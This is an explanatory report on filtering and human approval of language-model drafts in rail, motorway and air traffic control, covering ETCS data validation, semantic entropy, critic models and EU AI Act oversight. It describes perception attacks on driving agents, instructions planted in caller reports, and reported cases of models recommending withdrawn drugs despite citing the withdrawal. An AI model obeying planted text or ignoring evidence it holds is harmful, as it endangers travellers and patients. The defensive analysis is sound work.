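The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on track data. Transponders between the rails, called balises, send speed limits and distances to the train, and the onboard computer brakes if the driver goes too fast. A wrong entry in the data can leave a train without that protection. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS passed through a set of points near La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100. French accident investigators later recommended using verification, testing and formal-proof tools to validate ETCS data.

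*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such a tool at CLEARSY, a French safety-critical software company. The language model Claude drafts rules, file converters and scenarios for a railway simulator. A solver or the simulator then checks each draft, and an engineer reviews it before it is kept. The rules are written in the mathematical language of B (set theory, logic and arithmetic). The full B method also develops a specification step by step into software, but this project only checks data.

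One rule concerns balises in the same group on the same stretch of track. If x(b) is the position of balise b, then for every such pair with x(b₁) < x(b₂),

x(b₂) − x(b₁) ≥ 5 metres.

The solver tests every pair in the database and reports any that breaks the rule. If the rule and the data conversion are correct, it will find even a single bad pair, which an engineer inspecting a sample could miss. The solver reports separately when a database contains nothing to which a rule applies, such as a rule about loops on a line without loops, because showing the rule as passed would wrongly suggest that something had been checked.

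The team planted errors in a test database and ran 42 rules on it in about five minutes. The data satisfied 28 rules and broke 7, each of which corresponded to a planted error. The other 7 rules had nothing to check. This shows that the solver can find violations of the rules it is given, but because the team prepared both the errors and the rules, the test doesn't measure what share of a language model's mistakes the solver would catch. The team also ran three rules on one of the simulator's own databases, for a single-track line with six balises, and found no violations. All the data came from CLEARSY's training and demonstration scenarios, not from a customer's railway.

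Lecomte and Germain document one rejection in detail, as an example of the safeguard at work. Claude wrote a correctly structured scenario file, but the simulator did not load it because two checksums, which are codes computed from a file to reveal changes in it, were missing. A file with the right checksums and a wrong speed limit might have loaded. Tools and reviewers also caught mistakes more relevant to the track itself, including a confusion between positions measured along one segment and positions along the whole network.

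Coverage is still small, and the checks miss any error that breaks only rules the team has not formalised. The team extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications, but software can check only 43 of them from the track data alone. The others depend on the coded contents of balise messages, the behaviour of the onboard computer or operating procedures. The team has formalised 22 of the 43, or 15% of the 147. It has also added 60 engineering rules of its own, mostly about whether the data are internally consistent.

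Claude drafted the rules, and they can also be wrong. If it misread a clause of the specification the same way when writing both a rule and a scenario, the solver would find that the two agreed. Lecomte and Germain rely on human reviewers to catch such errors by comparing each rule with its clause. The review was still under way when they wrote, and they do not report how many rules reviewers rejected. They also warn that the model's abilities may change over time and that an engineer's input could contain planted instructions.

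The approach suits railways because the rules are standard and a company can reuse them on every new line. A motorway control centre would probably have to write most of its rules itself.

### The overturned lorry meets the filter

In the invented motorway control centre, the assistant's draft placed the lorry on the wrong carriageway and routed a detour over the closed Mill Bridge. Suppose the output filter runs all six kinds of check but can read only the ticket and the map, not the register of closures.

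| Check | Lorry on the wrong carriageway | Detour over the closed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Passes: the direction field is filled | Passes: the route field is filled |
| Permitted values | Passes: "southbound" is on the list | Passes: Mill Bridge is on the list |
| Numerical limits | Passes: the sign speeds are within range | Passes: the detour is short enough |
| Database lookup | Caught: the ticket has "northbound" | Passes: the map shows a through route |
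| Feasibility | Passes: the southbound detour is connected | Passes: the map has no closure |
| Formal rule: "every road on a detour is open" | Passes: the rule does not concern direction | Passes: every road on the map counts as open |

The lookup stops the draft, and the software returns it to the assistant with the mismatch marked. The second draft closes the northbound carriageway and diverts drivers from junction 11 over Mill Bridge to rejoin at junction 12. This draft passes all six checks, even though the bridge is still closed. The operator sees a plan with the correct carriageway and a row of passed checks beside it.

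With access to the register, the last three checks would each reject this draft, and the software would switch to the stored plan for a northbound closure. That plan has to go through the same checks, because whoever drew it up may have routed it over Mill Bridge when the bridge was open.

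## What do learned filters, second-model reviews and input screening catch?

Fixed rules cannot judge most free text, so developers also use trained models to check what a language model writes. These learned filters return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which they stop a draft. A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Researchers have tested these filters on simulated traffic, medical questions and prompts about imaginary places, but hardly at all in working control rooms.

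### Asking the same model again

The simplest learned check needs no reference data. The software runs the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and compares the answers. Answers that are guesses will often differ from one run to the next.

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, such as "the northbound side is shut" and "nothing can go north", so comparing their wording is not enough. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, compares their meanings. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, the software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In the grouping method that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes, a smaller model compares each new answer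 with one member of every existing group. The new answer joins a group if the two answers imply each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, gives the formula. If K answers fall into M groups and group k contains |Cₖ| of them, then

pₖ = |Cₖ| / K and H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

H is 0 when all the answers agree and log K when they all differ. *HalluScan* divides H by log K to get a score between 0 and 1.

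Suppose the motorway centre's software queries its assistant ten times about which carriageway the overturned lorry is on, and gets "northbound" six times and "southbound" four times. The entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, and dividing by ln 10 gives a score of 0.29. With only two possible answers, even an equal split would score only 0.30. A cut-off of 0.5, which might suit open-ended questions, would therefore never flag inconsistent answers about the carriageway.

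*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims. A model marks each of 25 repeated answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy of those three shares. A claim that all 25 answers contradict therefore scores 0, the same as one that all 25 support. A control centre using this version would also have to count the contradictions.

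Semantic entropy is designed to detect only some errors. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes it as an indicator of confabulation, a subset of hallucinations in which a model makes up statements. A model can also make the same mistake every time. The assistant's map marks Mill Bridge as a through route, so ten requests for a detour may well produce ten routes over the closed bridge. The entropy is then 0, which *HalluScan* would treat as a sign of factual grounding.

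More samples would not help, because the formula uses only the model's own answers. It measures how consistent those answers are, regardless of the bridge's actual condition. *Reliability Scales Inversely* classes SelfCheck-Prompt, which checks a claim for consistency with the model's other answers, as the same kind of detector. Both methods therefore miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

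Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* presents a method that uses less by estimating the entropy from the model's internal state. Because the probes are trained to reproduce the entropy score, even a perfect probe would pass the detour over Mill Bridge.

### Comparing claims with documents

A source-grounding check compares a model's draft with outside documents. The software splits the draft into separate claims and searches the documents for passages about each one. A trained model then classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not settling it. Unlike a database lookup, the check can use ordinary prose, such as an engineer's email saying that Mill Bridge will stay shut until further notice.

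The check can fail at every step. The search may miss the email because the engineer used the bridge's official number, or the model may misread the date. As with a lookup, if the documents do not cover a safety claim, the system should stop the draft or send it to the operator with the claim marked as unsupported.

A model's output still needs checking even if the model was given documents before writing. In the medical study *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models with web search about drugs that regulators had withdrawn. GPT-5.3 acknowledged one drug's withdrawal and still recommended it. The demonstration used only a few questions, but it shows that a model can have the right document and ignore it. Li and colleagues likewise want separate grounding checks for the explanations that models write about traffic forecasts.

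### When the software should decline

A filter can also make the software abstain, which leaves the decision to the operator or the fallback without a recommendation. This works well only if the filter's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the drafts it rates as 90% likely to be correct are in fact correct.

The cut-off depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a draft is right, b the benefit of a right one and c the cost of a wrong one. If declining costs nothing, submitting the draft is worthwhile when

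p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c).

Osama and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −0.25. Under that scheme, a model should answer whenever its answer has a more than 20% chance of being correct. If a control centre judged that a wrong detour does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, it would set this threshold at 90%. In practice, declining also does harm, because drivers get no warning while the operator writes her own plan, and this lowers the threshold.

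Abstention can't make up for an unreliable confidence score. If the score measures agreement among repeated answers, the detour over Mill Bridge gets the highest possible score, and the software submits it instead of abstaining.

### A second model as critic

In an adversarial review, a second model identifies a draft's important claims, searches for evidence against them, and either passes the draft or returns it with objections.

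Osama and colleagues tested such an audit on 103 multiple-choice medical questions. In each, the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a severe warning. When asked directly, five open-weight models had error rates of 90% to 99%, meaning they still recommended a drug on that share of the questions. In the audited version, three separate sets of instructions had the model choose a treatment, extract the drug's name and search the web for bans. If the audit found a ban, the software asked for another answer, up to three times, and then refused. Error rates fell to between 36% and 41%, an average drop of 58 percentage points.

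The audit may account for only part of the improvement, because the researchers changed several things at once. The audited version had web search, which the direct version lacked. It could also refuse, whereas the researchers instructed the direct version to end by naming the correct option. A single model with web search and permission to refuse might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one.

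Every question was also designed to draw out an unsafe answer, so a program that refused them all would have had an error rate of zero. The study gives no false alarm rate for questions with a safe answer. An operator needs that figure because she would soon ignore a critic that rejected half of all good detours. Although the auditor was searching for public records of bans, more than a third of the answers were still unsafe. Between 14% and 26% of the calls to the system's components failed, which may explain some of these errors.

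*Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* reports a more consistent improvement, but its score is little guide to whether an answer is true. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 310 prompts about subjects such as imaginary kingdoms and lost libraries. GPT-4o revised each answer twice, and another copy of GPT-4o scored all three versions. The score rises with factual-sounding claims and appeals to evidence, and falls with disclaimers and statements that the content is fictional. The average score fell from about 0.001 to −0.131, and the final version scored lower than the original on 302 of the 310 prompts.

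The instructions largely guaranteed that result. They barred the first model from adding disclaimers and required the reviewers to add them, so the score could fall even if no facts were corrected. In one example, the first revision still describes the spires of a library that never existed, but presents them as legend. On a road sign, a disclaimer would not stop drivers from following a false detour. The current version of the paper drops the improvements of up to 2,737% reported in the first version, because one part of the score had the wrong sign and the starting value was close to zero.

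An earlier experiment described in the same paper gives better evidence that critics can work. In 4,900 runs, models wrote about an invented Danish artist and other models reviewed the text. The most capable reviewers nearly always recognised that the artist was invented, and the writers then corrected between 85% and 100% of the texts. But an invented person is probably easier to spot than a text that treats a real bridge as open when it closed last night.

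### A reviewer at the traffic lights

A reviewer has only seconds to check a traffic signal decision. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a signal controller in simulations of three real junctions, in Songdo in South Korea, Yau Ma Tei in Hong Kong and Massy in France. A model that can read images describes each camera's view in words, and a language model decides whether the scene is routine. In routine traffic, a model trained by trial and error picks the next phase. When the description mentions an ambulance or other special vehicle, language models instead summarise the traffic for each phase, choose a phase and review the choice.

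In one worked example, Wang and colleagues describe the reviewer as verifying compliance with emergency-priority rules, but its published prompt only requires it to confirm that the chosen phase is on the list of available phases and return it in a set format. The software then checks the result against the list again and, after a set number of failures, hands the decision to the trained controller. The language model's review takes about half a second, while ordinary code could make the same comparison almost instantly. The model's one possible advantage is that it can suggest a sensible replacement for an unavailable phase.

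Removing the reviewer made little difference. At Songdo, emergency vehicles waited an average of 7.48 seconds with the reviewer and 8.12 seconds without it. Their travel time was 48.88 seconds with it and 49.96 seconds without it, but Wang and colleagues report 49.88 seconds for the complete system in their main results, which would leave almost no difference. They attribute the small effect to the rarity of invalid choices.

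They also swapped the models used for the different steps. The table shows the average travel time of emergency vehicles in seconds. The column for the best other controller covers conventional and trained controllers, none of which use a language model.

| Junction | Best other controller | VLMLight | VLMLight, smaller image model | VLMLight, smaller reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songdo | 69.7 | 49.9 | 76.1 | 51.9 |
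| Yau Ma Tei | 33.2 | 13.5 | 30.3 | 13.3 |
| Massy | 54.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 | 53.7 |

When the system used a smaller image model, emergency vehicles at Songdo and Massy took longer than under a controller with no language model. Wang and colleagues think the smaller model missed some emergency vehicles and mistook ordinary vehicles for special ones, so the ordinary vehicles got green lights they did not need. The reviewer could not have caught either mistake, because it did not receive the images and every signal phase involved was legal.

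### Two models, one mistake

A reviewer that reads the same faulty description as the planner will tend to agree with the planner. Giving the reviewer direct access to the camera would help more than using a larger model that reads the same text.

Shared training can have a similar effect. If two models were trained on the same old web pages about Mill Bridge, both may wrongly report that it is open, even if different companies built them. Osama and colleagues used a single model for every role, so the auditor started with the same outdated drug information as the clinician, but the web search gave it new evidence. Without such evidence, a reviewer might still catch a reasoning error or a contradiction within the draft, but it is unlikely to catch a factual error that both models share.

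Before relying on a second model as a reviewer, a control centre can measure how often the two models fail together by running both on past incidents with known outcomes and counting the first model's errors that the reviewer misses. The centre has to measure the reviewer's catch rate on mistakes that the first model really makes, because errors planted by a tester may be much easier to find.

### Old, conflicting and distorted readings

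Some wrong proposals begin with bad data. Li and colleagues want independent checks on a model's summary of traffic conditions before an analyst uses it. These checks should confirm that the sources are up to date, that times and locations match and that the numbers are consistent. For incidents, they should also look for missing critical facts.

An input filter can easily check the age of readings if each has a reliable timestamp, but conflicts between readings are harder to resolve. Suppose the patrol officer's ticket places the lorry on the northbound carriageway, but a camera labelled "northbound" shows traffic moving freely. The ticket could be wrong, or someone could have turned the camera round for maintenance. The filter can detect the disagreement but can't determine which source is right. It should pass both reports to the operator rather than blend them, because a blend would describe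 slow northbound traffic, which neither source reported.

Deliberate distortion is harder still. Song, Ozmen and colleagues studied it in self-driving cars in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024). Their system, Hudson, turns the list of objects that a car's sensors have detected over several moments into a text description. A language model looks in the description for things that make no sense, such as a 100 km/h sign in a school zone, a pedestrian moving at 70 km/h, or a stop sign that turns into a speed limit. It then chooses an action such as slowing down or changing lane.

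The researchers tested Hudson's driving instructions in a simulator by adding, removing, relabelling or moving objects. With the instructions, GPT-4 detected 83.3% of the attacks and made safe decisions in 86.4% of cases. The corresponding figures were 63.6% and 73.9% for Llama-3-8B, and 73.6% and 80% for Gemma-1.1-7B. Without the instructions, GPT-4 treated the scene description as accurate, detected no attacks and made safe decisions in only 48 of 330 cases (15%).

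The average for GPT-4 covers 3,300 cases and hides large differences between attacks.

| Attack on the car's perception | GPT-4 noticed it | GPT-4 decided safely |
|---|---|---|
| Object relabelled or removed | 100% | 100% |
| False stop sign added | 90% | 13% |
| Pedestrian shifted into the car's path | 25% | 73% |
| Vehicle ahead shifted out of its lane | 48% | 45% |

GPT-4 usually flagged a false stop sign as suspicious but stopped anyway, as the attacker wanted. With the shifted pedestrian, it often avoided an unnecessary stop without detecting anything wrong. A control room would also need to measure both detection and the resulting draft, since a warning about a doubtful report is of little use if the draft still follows the report.

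Hudson also flagged 7 of 100 untampered scenes. Five showed empty roads. In the other two, a simulator bug had changed a vehicle's identification number, so the data did contain a real fault. If one scene in 1,000 were under attack, a false alarm rate of 7% would produce about 70 false alarms for every attack.

GPT-4 was also slow, taking an average of 11.8 seconds to reply, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 350 metres. An operator reviewing a camera report could wait that long. Hudson also depended on several moments of clean data from before each attack and became less reliable with fewer. It would have no clean data for a sensor that someone had tampered with from the start.

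The three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Song and colleagues excluded models that process camera images directly, because an attacker could hide misleading content in the scene itself. Later traffic systems do use such models. VLMLight, published the following year, begins with one, and its tests include no tampered images. Li and colleagues treat automated-driving studies as context that may carry over to traffic management, which is a fair way to read Hudson's results.

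### Instructions inside an incident report

Hudson's language model receives only a fixed template, so an attacker can change an object's speed or position but cannot add a sentence. A traffic control centre's assistant lacks this protection because members of the public write or dictate some of its input, and a caller can include an instruction to reopen a closed lane.

A screening model can score incoming text for signs of such instructions and hold back suspicious passages. This is worth doing because it can stop crude attempts. But learned filters become weaker when people adapt to them, so a high catch rate on old examples is weak evidence of how well a filter will stop a determined attacker. The screen also can't catch a caller who falsely reports that the lane is clear, because that report contains no such instructions.

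A safer design allows for some planted text getting through and limits what it can do. One way is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the data and commands that its task requires. The assistant that reads public reports can write drafts, but it has no password for the road signs. A separate program holds that password and acts only on drafts that an operator has approved. Even if planted text corrupts the whole draft, the signs don't change without that approval. Li and colleagues recommend checking permissions on database queries, which applies the same idea to what a model may read.

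Source labels record where each piece of information came from, such as a caller, a patrol officer or the closure register. The model may still follow a caller's instruction despite the label, so ordinary software has to enforce what each source can authorize. For example, it could block the reopening of a lane when the only evidence is a caller's report. The labels also have to be kept whenever the text is rewritten. If the assistant merges a call and an officer's ticket into one unlabelled summary, the operator can't tell which one reported the lane clear.

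Finally, an independent check looks at the proposed action instead of the text that led to it. Before the lane reopens, a program reads the closure register and requests confirmation from a camera or an officer at the scene. The program never reads the caller's report, so clever wording cannot influence it. The same check would stop an honest caller's mistake or a detail the model made up. It would fail if the attacker could also edit the register, so the assistant should not have write access to it.

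### Clean inputs still produce errors

Input screening cannot prevent hallucinations that arise from accurate data, and these account for most of the measured errors. The models that gave wrong answers to air traffic calls, database questions and route requests had inputs that nobody had tampered with. The medical questions contained no hidden instructions either, yet the unaudited models failed on at least nine out of ten.

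## Which decisions should wait for human approval, and what must the gate contain?

Some wrong drafts will pass every filter, so a control centre has to decide which actions also need a person's approval. People cannot approve every action, because some are due before anyone could read the proposal. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that approving every decision by hand would defeat the purpose of automation and could create new safety risks. Yi wants regulators and operators to define which decisions software may take, which need a person's confirmation, and which emergency decisions software may take alone for people to review afterwards. Each centre would still have to sort its own decisions into these categories.

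### Four questions about each type of action

Before it installs the software, a centre can sort its actions by asking four questions about each type. The answers should describe the worst plausible error, because a typical draft will look harmless.

Whether a decision should wait for human approval depends first on how severe an error could be. If a wrong action would only cause some delay, the software can act within fixed limits and staff can review a sample of its actions later.

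If someone could get hurt, the centre asks whether staff would notice the error and undo the action before it did harm. An operator can blank a road sign in seconds, but drivers who have already left the motorway won't see the correction. If staff can reliably reverse an action in time, a veto may be enough.

Next comes the time available for a person to decide:

t(person) = t(deadline) − t(model) − t(filter) − t(action).

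Here t(deadline) is the time from the event until the action would be too late, and the other terms are the times the model, the filter and the equipment need. Li and colleagues warn that average response times hide the delays of a busy system, so a centre should use response times from the slow cases instead.

The last question is how long a competent person needs to check the proposal against evidence that the model did not write. If this takes t(check), an approval gate is useful only when

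t(check) ≤ t(person).

Suppose a detour helps only if the signs change within 10 minutes, and the software and signs together take one minute. That leaves the operator nine minutes to review the draft. The gate is workable if she can check the closure register and a camera in two minutes. Without a register to check, she could spend all nine minutes reading the draft and still not know whether the bridge is open.

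When a dangerous and irreversible action fails this last test, an approval button doesn't make it safe. The centre should either keep the model out of that decision and leave it to a trained person or conventional equipment, or have someone approve a small set of responses in advance.

### From road signs to aircraft separation

The table applies the four questions to five actions. The arrangements are examples, and a centre with better cameras or slower software might choose differently.

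| Action | Worst plausible error | Can staff undo it in time? | Time for a person to check | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign message | Drivers enter a blocked lane | Only for drivers still to come | A minute or more | Approval to remove a warning, veto for adding one |
| Detour | Lorries reach a closed or weak bridge | Only for drivers still to come | Several minutes | Approval |
| Signal phase | A long queue, or a delayed ambulance | Usually, at the next phase | Under four seconds | Automatic within fixed limits |
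| Flight reroute | Flights planned into bad weather or short of fuel | Yes, before departure | Often hours | Approval, with a second check |
| Separation instruction | A collision | No | Seconds | Controller decides without a language model's draft |

A needless "slow down" message on a sign delays drivers slightly, while a false "lane open" can send them into stationary traffic. The software can therefore post a warning from a fixed template unless an operator objects, but it must wait for the operator's approval before removing one.

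A detour and its warning also need separate approval. If both are in the same draft, drivers get no warning while the operator studies the route. Separate drafts let her post the warning at once and then take a few minutes to check the bridge on the detour.

A person does not have time to approve each signal phase. Li and colleagues report that VLMLight's reasoning steps took between 9.35 and 11.48 seconds of a 13-second phase window at its three simulated junctions. That leaves a person between 1.5 and 3.7 seconds, minus any time spent on filtering. An engineer can instead approve the timing limits, the list of permitted phases and the fallback in advance. These prevent conflicting green lights, though an ambulance may still wait longer than it should.

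A flight reroute planned in the morning can wait for the next planning webinar. The flow manager can compare it with the forecast and airport capacity, while each airline's dispatcher checks fuel. Once the aircraft is in the air, the same reroute must go through the pilot and controller, who have much less time, so it needs its own entry in the centre's list.

Controllers have too little time to approve a model's separation instructions and no quick way to verify them. A conflict alert gives the controller two minutes at most, and to check a suggestion she would have to work out the geometry herself, by which point she would have her own answer. The models in the air traffic test were wrong so often that reading their drafts would mostly waste her time.

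### What the operator has to see

Suppose the output filter in the invented motorway control centre can now read the closure register. It has rejected the draft route over Mill Bridge, and the assistant proposes a different one at 07:46. The approval screen might contain the following.

| Item | Entry on the screen |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Northbound signs 14 to 17 show "Road closed, leave at J11" until 09:00; detour by the bypass to J12 |
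| Sources and their age | Officer's ticket, 6 minutes; camera image, 20 seconds; closure register, 16 minutes |
| Alternatives | Stored plan for a northbound closure, 10 minutes slower; warning only |
| Filter's findings | Direction matches the ticket; no closures on the route; height of one underpass not checked |
| Authority | Duty operator may set the signs; the county must agree to the use of the bypass |
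| If nobody answers | After 3 minutes, keep the warning, post no detour and call the supervisor |
| Log | Everything above, software versions, the operator's decision and its time |

The exact action shown to the operator for approval has to come from the command that the software will send. If the operator instead approves a summary written by the assistant, it may read "northbound" while the command addresses the southbound signs. Ordinary code can translate the command into plain words without a language model.

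Li and colleagues want operators to be able to distinguish retrieved facts, calculated results and the model's interpretation. They warn that confident wording and plausible reasoning can encourage people to rely on weakly supported advice. They also recommend showing the age of each observation and any conflict between sources. On this screen, the operator can see from the register's age that a bridge could have closed in the past 16 minutes without appearing in it.

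The filter's findings must list what it could not check. For example, if the height of an underpass is missing from the data, a list of only passed checks would hide that gap, even though the height is what the operator most needs to look up before she sends lorries there.

Alternatives help only if they are workable. A model asked for three options may produce one sensible detour and two absurd ones, which makes the first look better than it is. The gate should therefore always show the stored plan and the option of posting only a warning, and neither should depend on the model.

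The software must also check that the person at the screen has the authority to approve this action. Li and colleagues want agencies to assign approval responsibilities before a trial begins. In the example, the duty operator can't approve traffic on the county's road, even if the route is good.

To help settle questions of liability, Li and colleagues recommend records that link each recommendation and approval decision to the versions of the model and its tools. An investigator could then separate what the supplier, the agency and the operator each contributed. The World Economic Forum article adds the options the system considered, its reasons for choosing one, and every handover between a person and a system. Since a language model can invent its reasons, the log should also keep the inputs and database queries so that investigators can repeat the checks.

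### When nobody answers

Every gate needs a rule for what happens when the human doesn't respond, and no single rule suits every action. Li and colleagues list three possible responses to a failure or timeout: continue an approved policy, withhold the advice, or pass the decision to an operator. They want responsibility for each to be clear beforehand.

If nobody approves the motorway detour, the system can withhold it as long as the warning stays up. A junction always needs a signal phase to follow, so the controller continues with a fixed-time plan. If a flight reroute goes unanswered, the existing flight plan stays in force, which is acceptable only while the forecast behind it still holds. Two converging aircraft have no such safe default, because doing nothing lets them converge. This is another reason to keep separation instructions out of an approval queue.

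Like any fallback, the default has to pass the same checks as the draft, and the gate's time limit should leave enough time to carry out the default. If a detour has to be in place within 10 minutes and the stored plan takes 4 minutes to set up, the gate has to close within 6 minutes.

The log has to record a timeout as a timeout. If the software enters it as an approval, a later reader will believe that someone examined the plan.

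### Why a changed action needs a new approval

An operator who approves signs 14 to 17 has judged only those signs. If the assistant then redrafts the message, or another program corrects a junction number, drivers could see an instruction that nobody has checked. Programmers call this kind of problem a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and attackers can exploit it by waiting for approval before altering the command.

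To close the gap, software can compute a fingerprint of the approved command, a short code that changes if any character changes. Just before execution it computes the fingerprint again. The command goes out only if

h(action to execute) = h(approved action) and time now < expiry time,

where h is the fingerprint function. Any difference voids the approval and sends the new version back through the filter and the gate.

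The operator should approve the message again even after a harmless edit, such as a spelling correction. This may annoy her, but a rule that exempts small changes would need a definition of "small", and changing "J11" to "J12" alters only one character but sends drivers to the wrong exit. If the operator edits the draft herself, the filter has to check her version too, since she can also mistype a sign number.

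Conditions can also change after approval, even if the command doesn't. Suppose the county closes the bypass a minute after she approves the detour. The fingerprints would still match, so the software has to repeat the register lookup just before it sets the signs. The expiry time covers changes that no database records. Longer actions need further checks after they start. Yi likewise asks whether a permission remains valid when the weather, the data quality or the software's behaviour changes.

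### Four ways to choose what people review

A centre can send an operator every draft, only high-severity actions, or only drafts the software is uncertain about, or it can let everything proceed unless the operator vetoes it. These policies can produce very different results from the same drafts.

In the earlier example, 175 plans passed the filter in a month and 4 of them were wrong. Suppose 35 of the 175 propose high-severity actions, and 2 of those 35 are wrong. An uncertainty score flags 30 plans, 5 of them high-severity, but the only wrong plan it flags is a low-severity one. Under the veto rule, suppose the operator opens 105 plans before the time to veto them runs out, and wrong plans are no more likely than others to be opened.

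| Policy | Plans a person checks | Wrong plans that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every plan | 175 | 0 |
| Approve high-severity plans | 35 | 2, both low-severity |
| Approve uncertain plans | 30 | 3, including both high-severity ones |
| Approve high-severity or uncertain plans | 60 | 1, low-severity |
| Act unless vetoed | 105 | 1.6 on average |

The operator in the example checked all 175 plans but stopped only 1 of the 4 wrong ones, and her catch rate might change if she had fewer to read. The last column therefore gives the errors that would pass even if she caught every wrong plan she checked.

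Requiring human approval only for high-severity plans depends on rating severity correctly. If the model rates its own drafts, one misreading can cause both the error and the low rating. An assistant that mistakes a blocked lane for a blocked hard shoulder will write the wrong message and rate it minor. A fixed table of which action types need approval is safer, because any command that opens a lane then goes to the operator, whatever the model concluded about the incident. Low-severity errors can still add up, for instance when the same poor sign message delays thousands of drivers every morning.

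A more serious weakness of uncertainty-based routing is that it lets confident errors through. If u is the uncertainty score of a draft and τ the threshold, the operator sees the draft only when u > τ. The assistant consistently proposes a detour over the closed Mill Bridge, so the draft has a semantic entropy of 0 and no threshold of zero or more will send it to her. She reviews only drafts where the model's answers vary, some of which are correct, and its consistent mistakes appear on the road signs without review.

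An uncertainty score is still useful for adding plans to the approval queue. In the table, sending reviewers every plan that is either high-severity or uncertain leaves one wrong plan unchecked and takes about a third of the work of reviewing them all. The score should never be used to remove a high-severity plan from the queue.

Staff can also review a random sample of the plans that bypassed them, but this reveals rare errors slowly. If 115 plans a month go unchecked and one is wrong, a sample of 12 has only about a 10% chance of including it. A centre would need many months of samples, or reports from drivers and patrol officers, to learn which errors its routing misses.

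A veto lets through whatever the operator doesn't reach in time, so it fails most often during a major incident, when many drafts arrive at once. That risk may be acceptable for actions that staff can easily reverse.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. The article does not require an approval gate for transport.

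Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match, though police and border authorities may be exempt. A road agency could therefore comply by having a person approve outputs, veto them or stop the system, if that measure suits the risk.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that checklists drawn from Article 14 may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. Items on such checklists include whether overseers have had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. For a signal phase, a centre could tick both even though its operator has less than four seconds to decide.

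### Which transport systems does the Act reach?

Road traffic is the only transport operation listed as critical infrastructure in Annex III of the EU AI Act, alongside digital infrastructure and utilities. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic management are high-risk because their failure could endanger lives.

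*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or user assistance do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

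The motorway assistant shows how hard this line can be to draw. Its supplier could market it as an efficiency tool for shortening queues, but a wrong draft can send drivers towards a closed bridge, which suggests it is a safety component. The supplier might reply that an operator has to approve each draft, so a software failure alone endangers nobody. The definition does not mention human approval. If regulators accepted the supplier's argument, adding a weak gate could take a system outside the rules meant to make oversight effective.

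The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a separate section on road traffic. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as setting a narrow test for high-risk classification, since a system must meet several conditions at once.

The Act mostly covers rail and aviation equipment through sector law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the relevant laws, including those on rail interoperability, marine equipment and motor vehicles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in products under these laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. Oversight duties apply once legislators or the Commission write them into the sector's rules.

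Civil aviation follows this pattern. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the July amendment extended an existing duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. When the Commission makes rules under those articles for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. Aviation authorities keep their own approval and enforcement systems. The wording "take into account" also lets the Commission write rules that suit a two-minute conflict alert better than a general provision would.

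The amendment also moved the dates.

| System | How the oversight rules reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New safety component for road traffic | Directly, through Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Road traffic system already in service, for use by a public authority | Directly, through Article 14 | 2 August 2030 |
| AI safety component in rail or aviation products | Through sector rules | High-risk classification applies from 2 August 2028; duties depend on those rules |

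A road traffic system in service before December 2027 comes under the rules earlier if its design changes significantly after that. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change. A system that no public authority uses can stay outside the rules indefinitely if its design stays the same. The original date for road traffic systems was 2 August 2026, so an agency that had prepared for it gained 16 months.

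### Aviation's own levels of authority

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how much authority the software has. At level 1, software assists a person by presenting information (1A) or supporting a choice of action (1B). At level 2, people and software work as a team, and the software may take some decisions or actions under human oversight. Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which people have only a limited safeguarding role or none.

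A tool that proposes a reroute and waits for a flow manager to approve it would probably fall under EASA's level 1B. If it used the same model but sent the reroute unless the manager objected, it would be closer to level 2. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2. The adopted text may differ.

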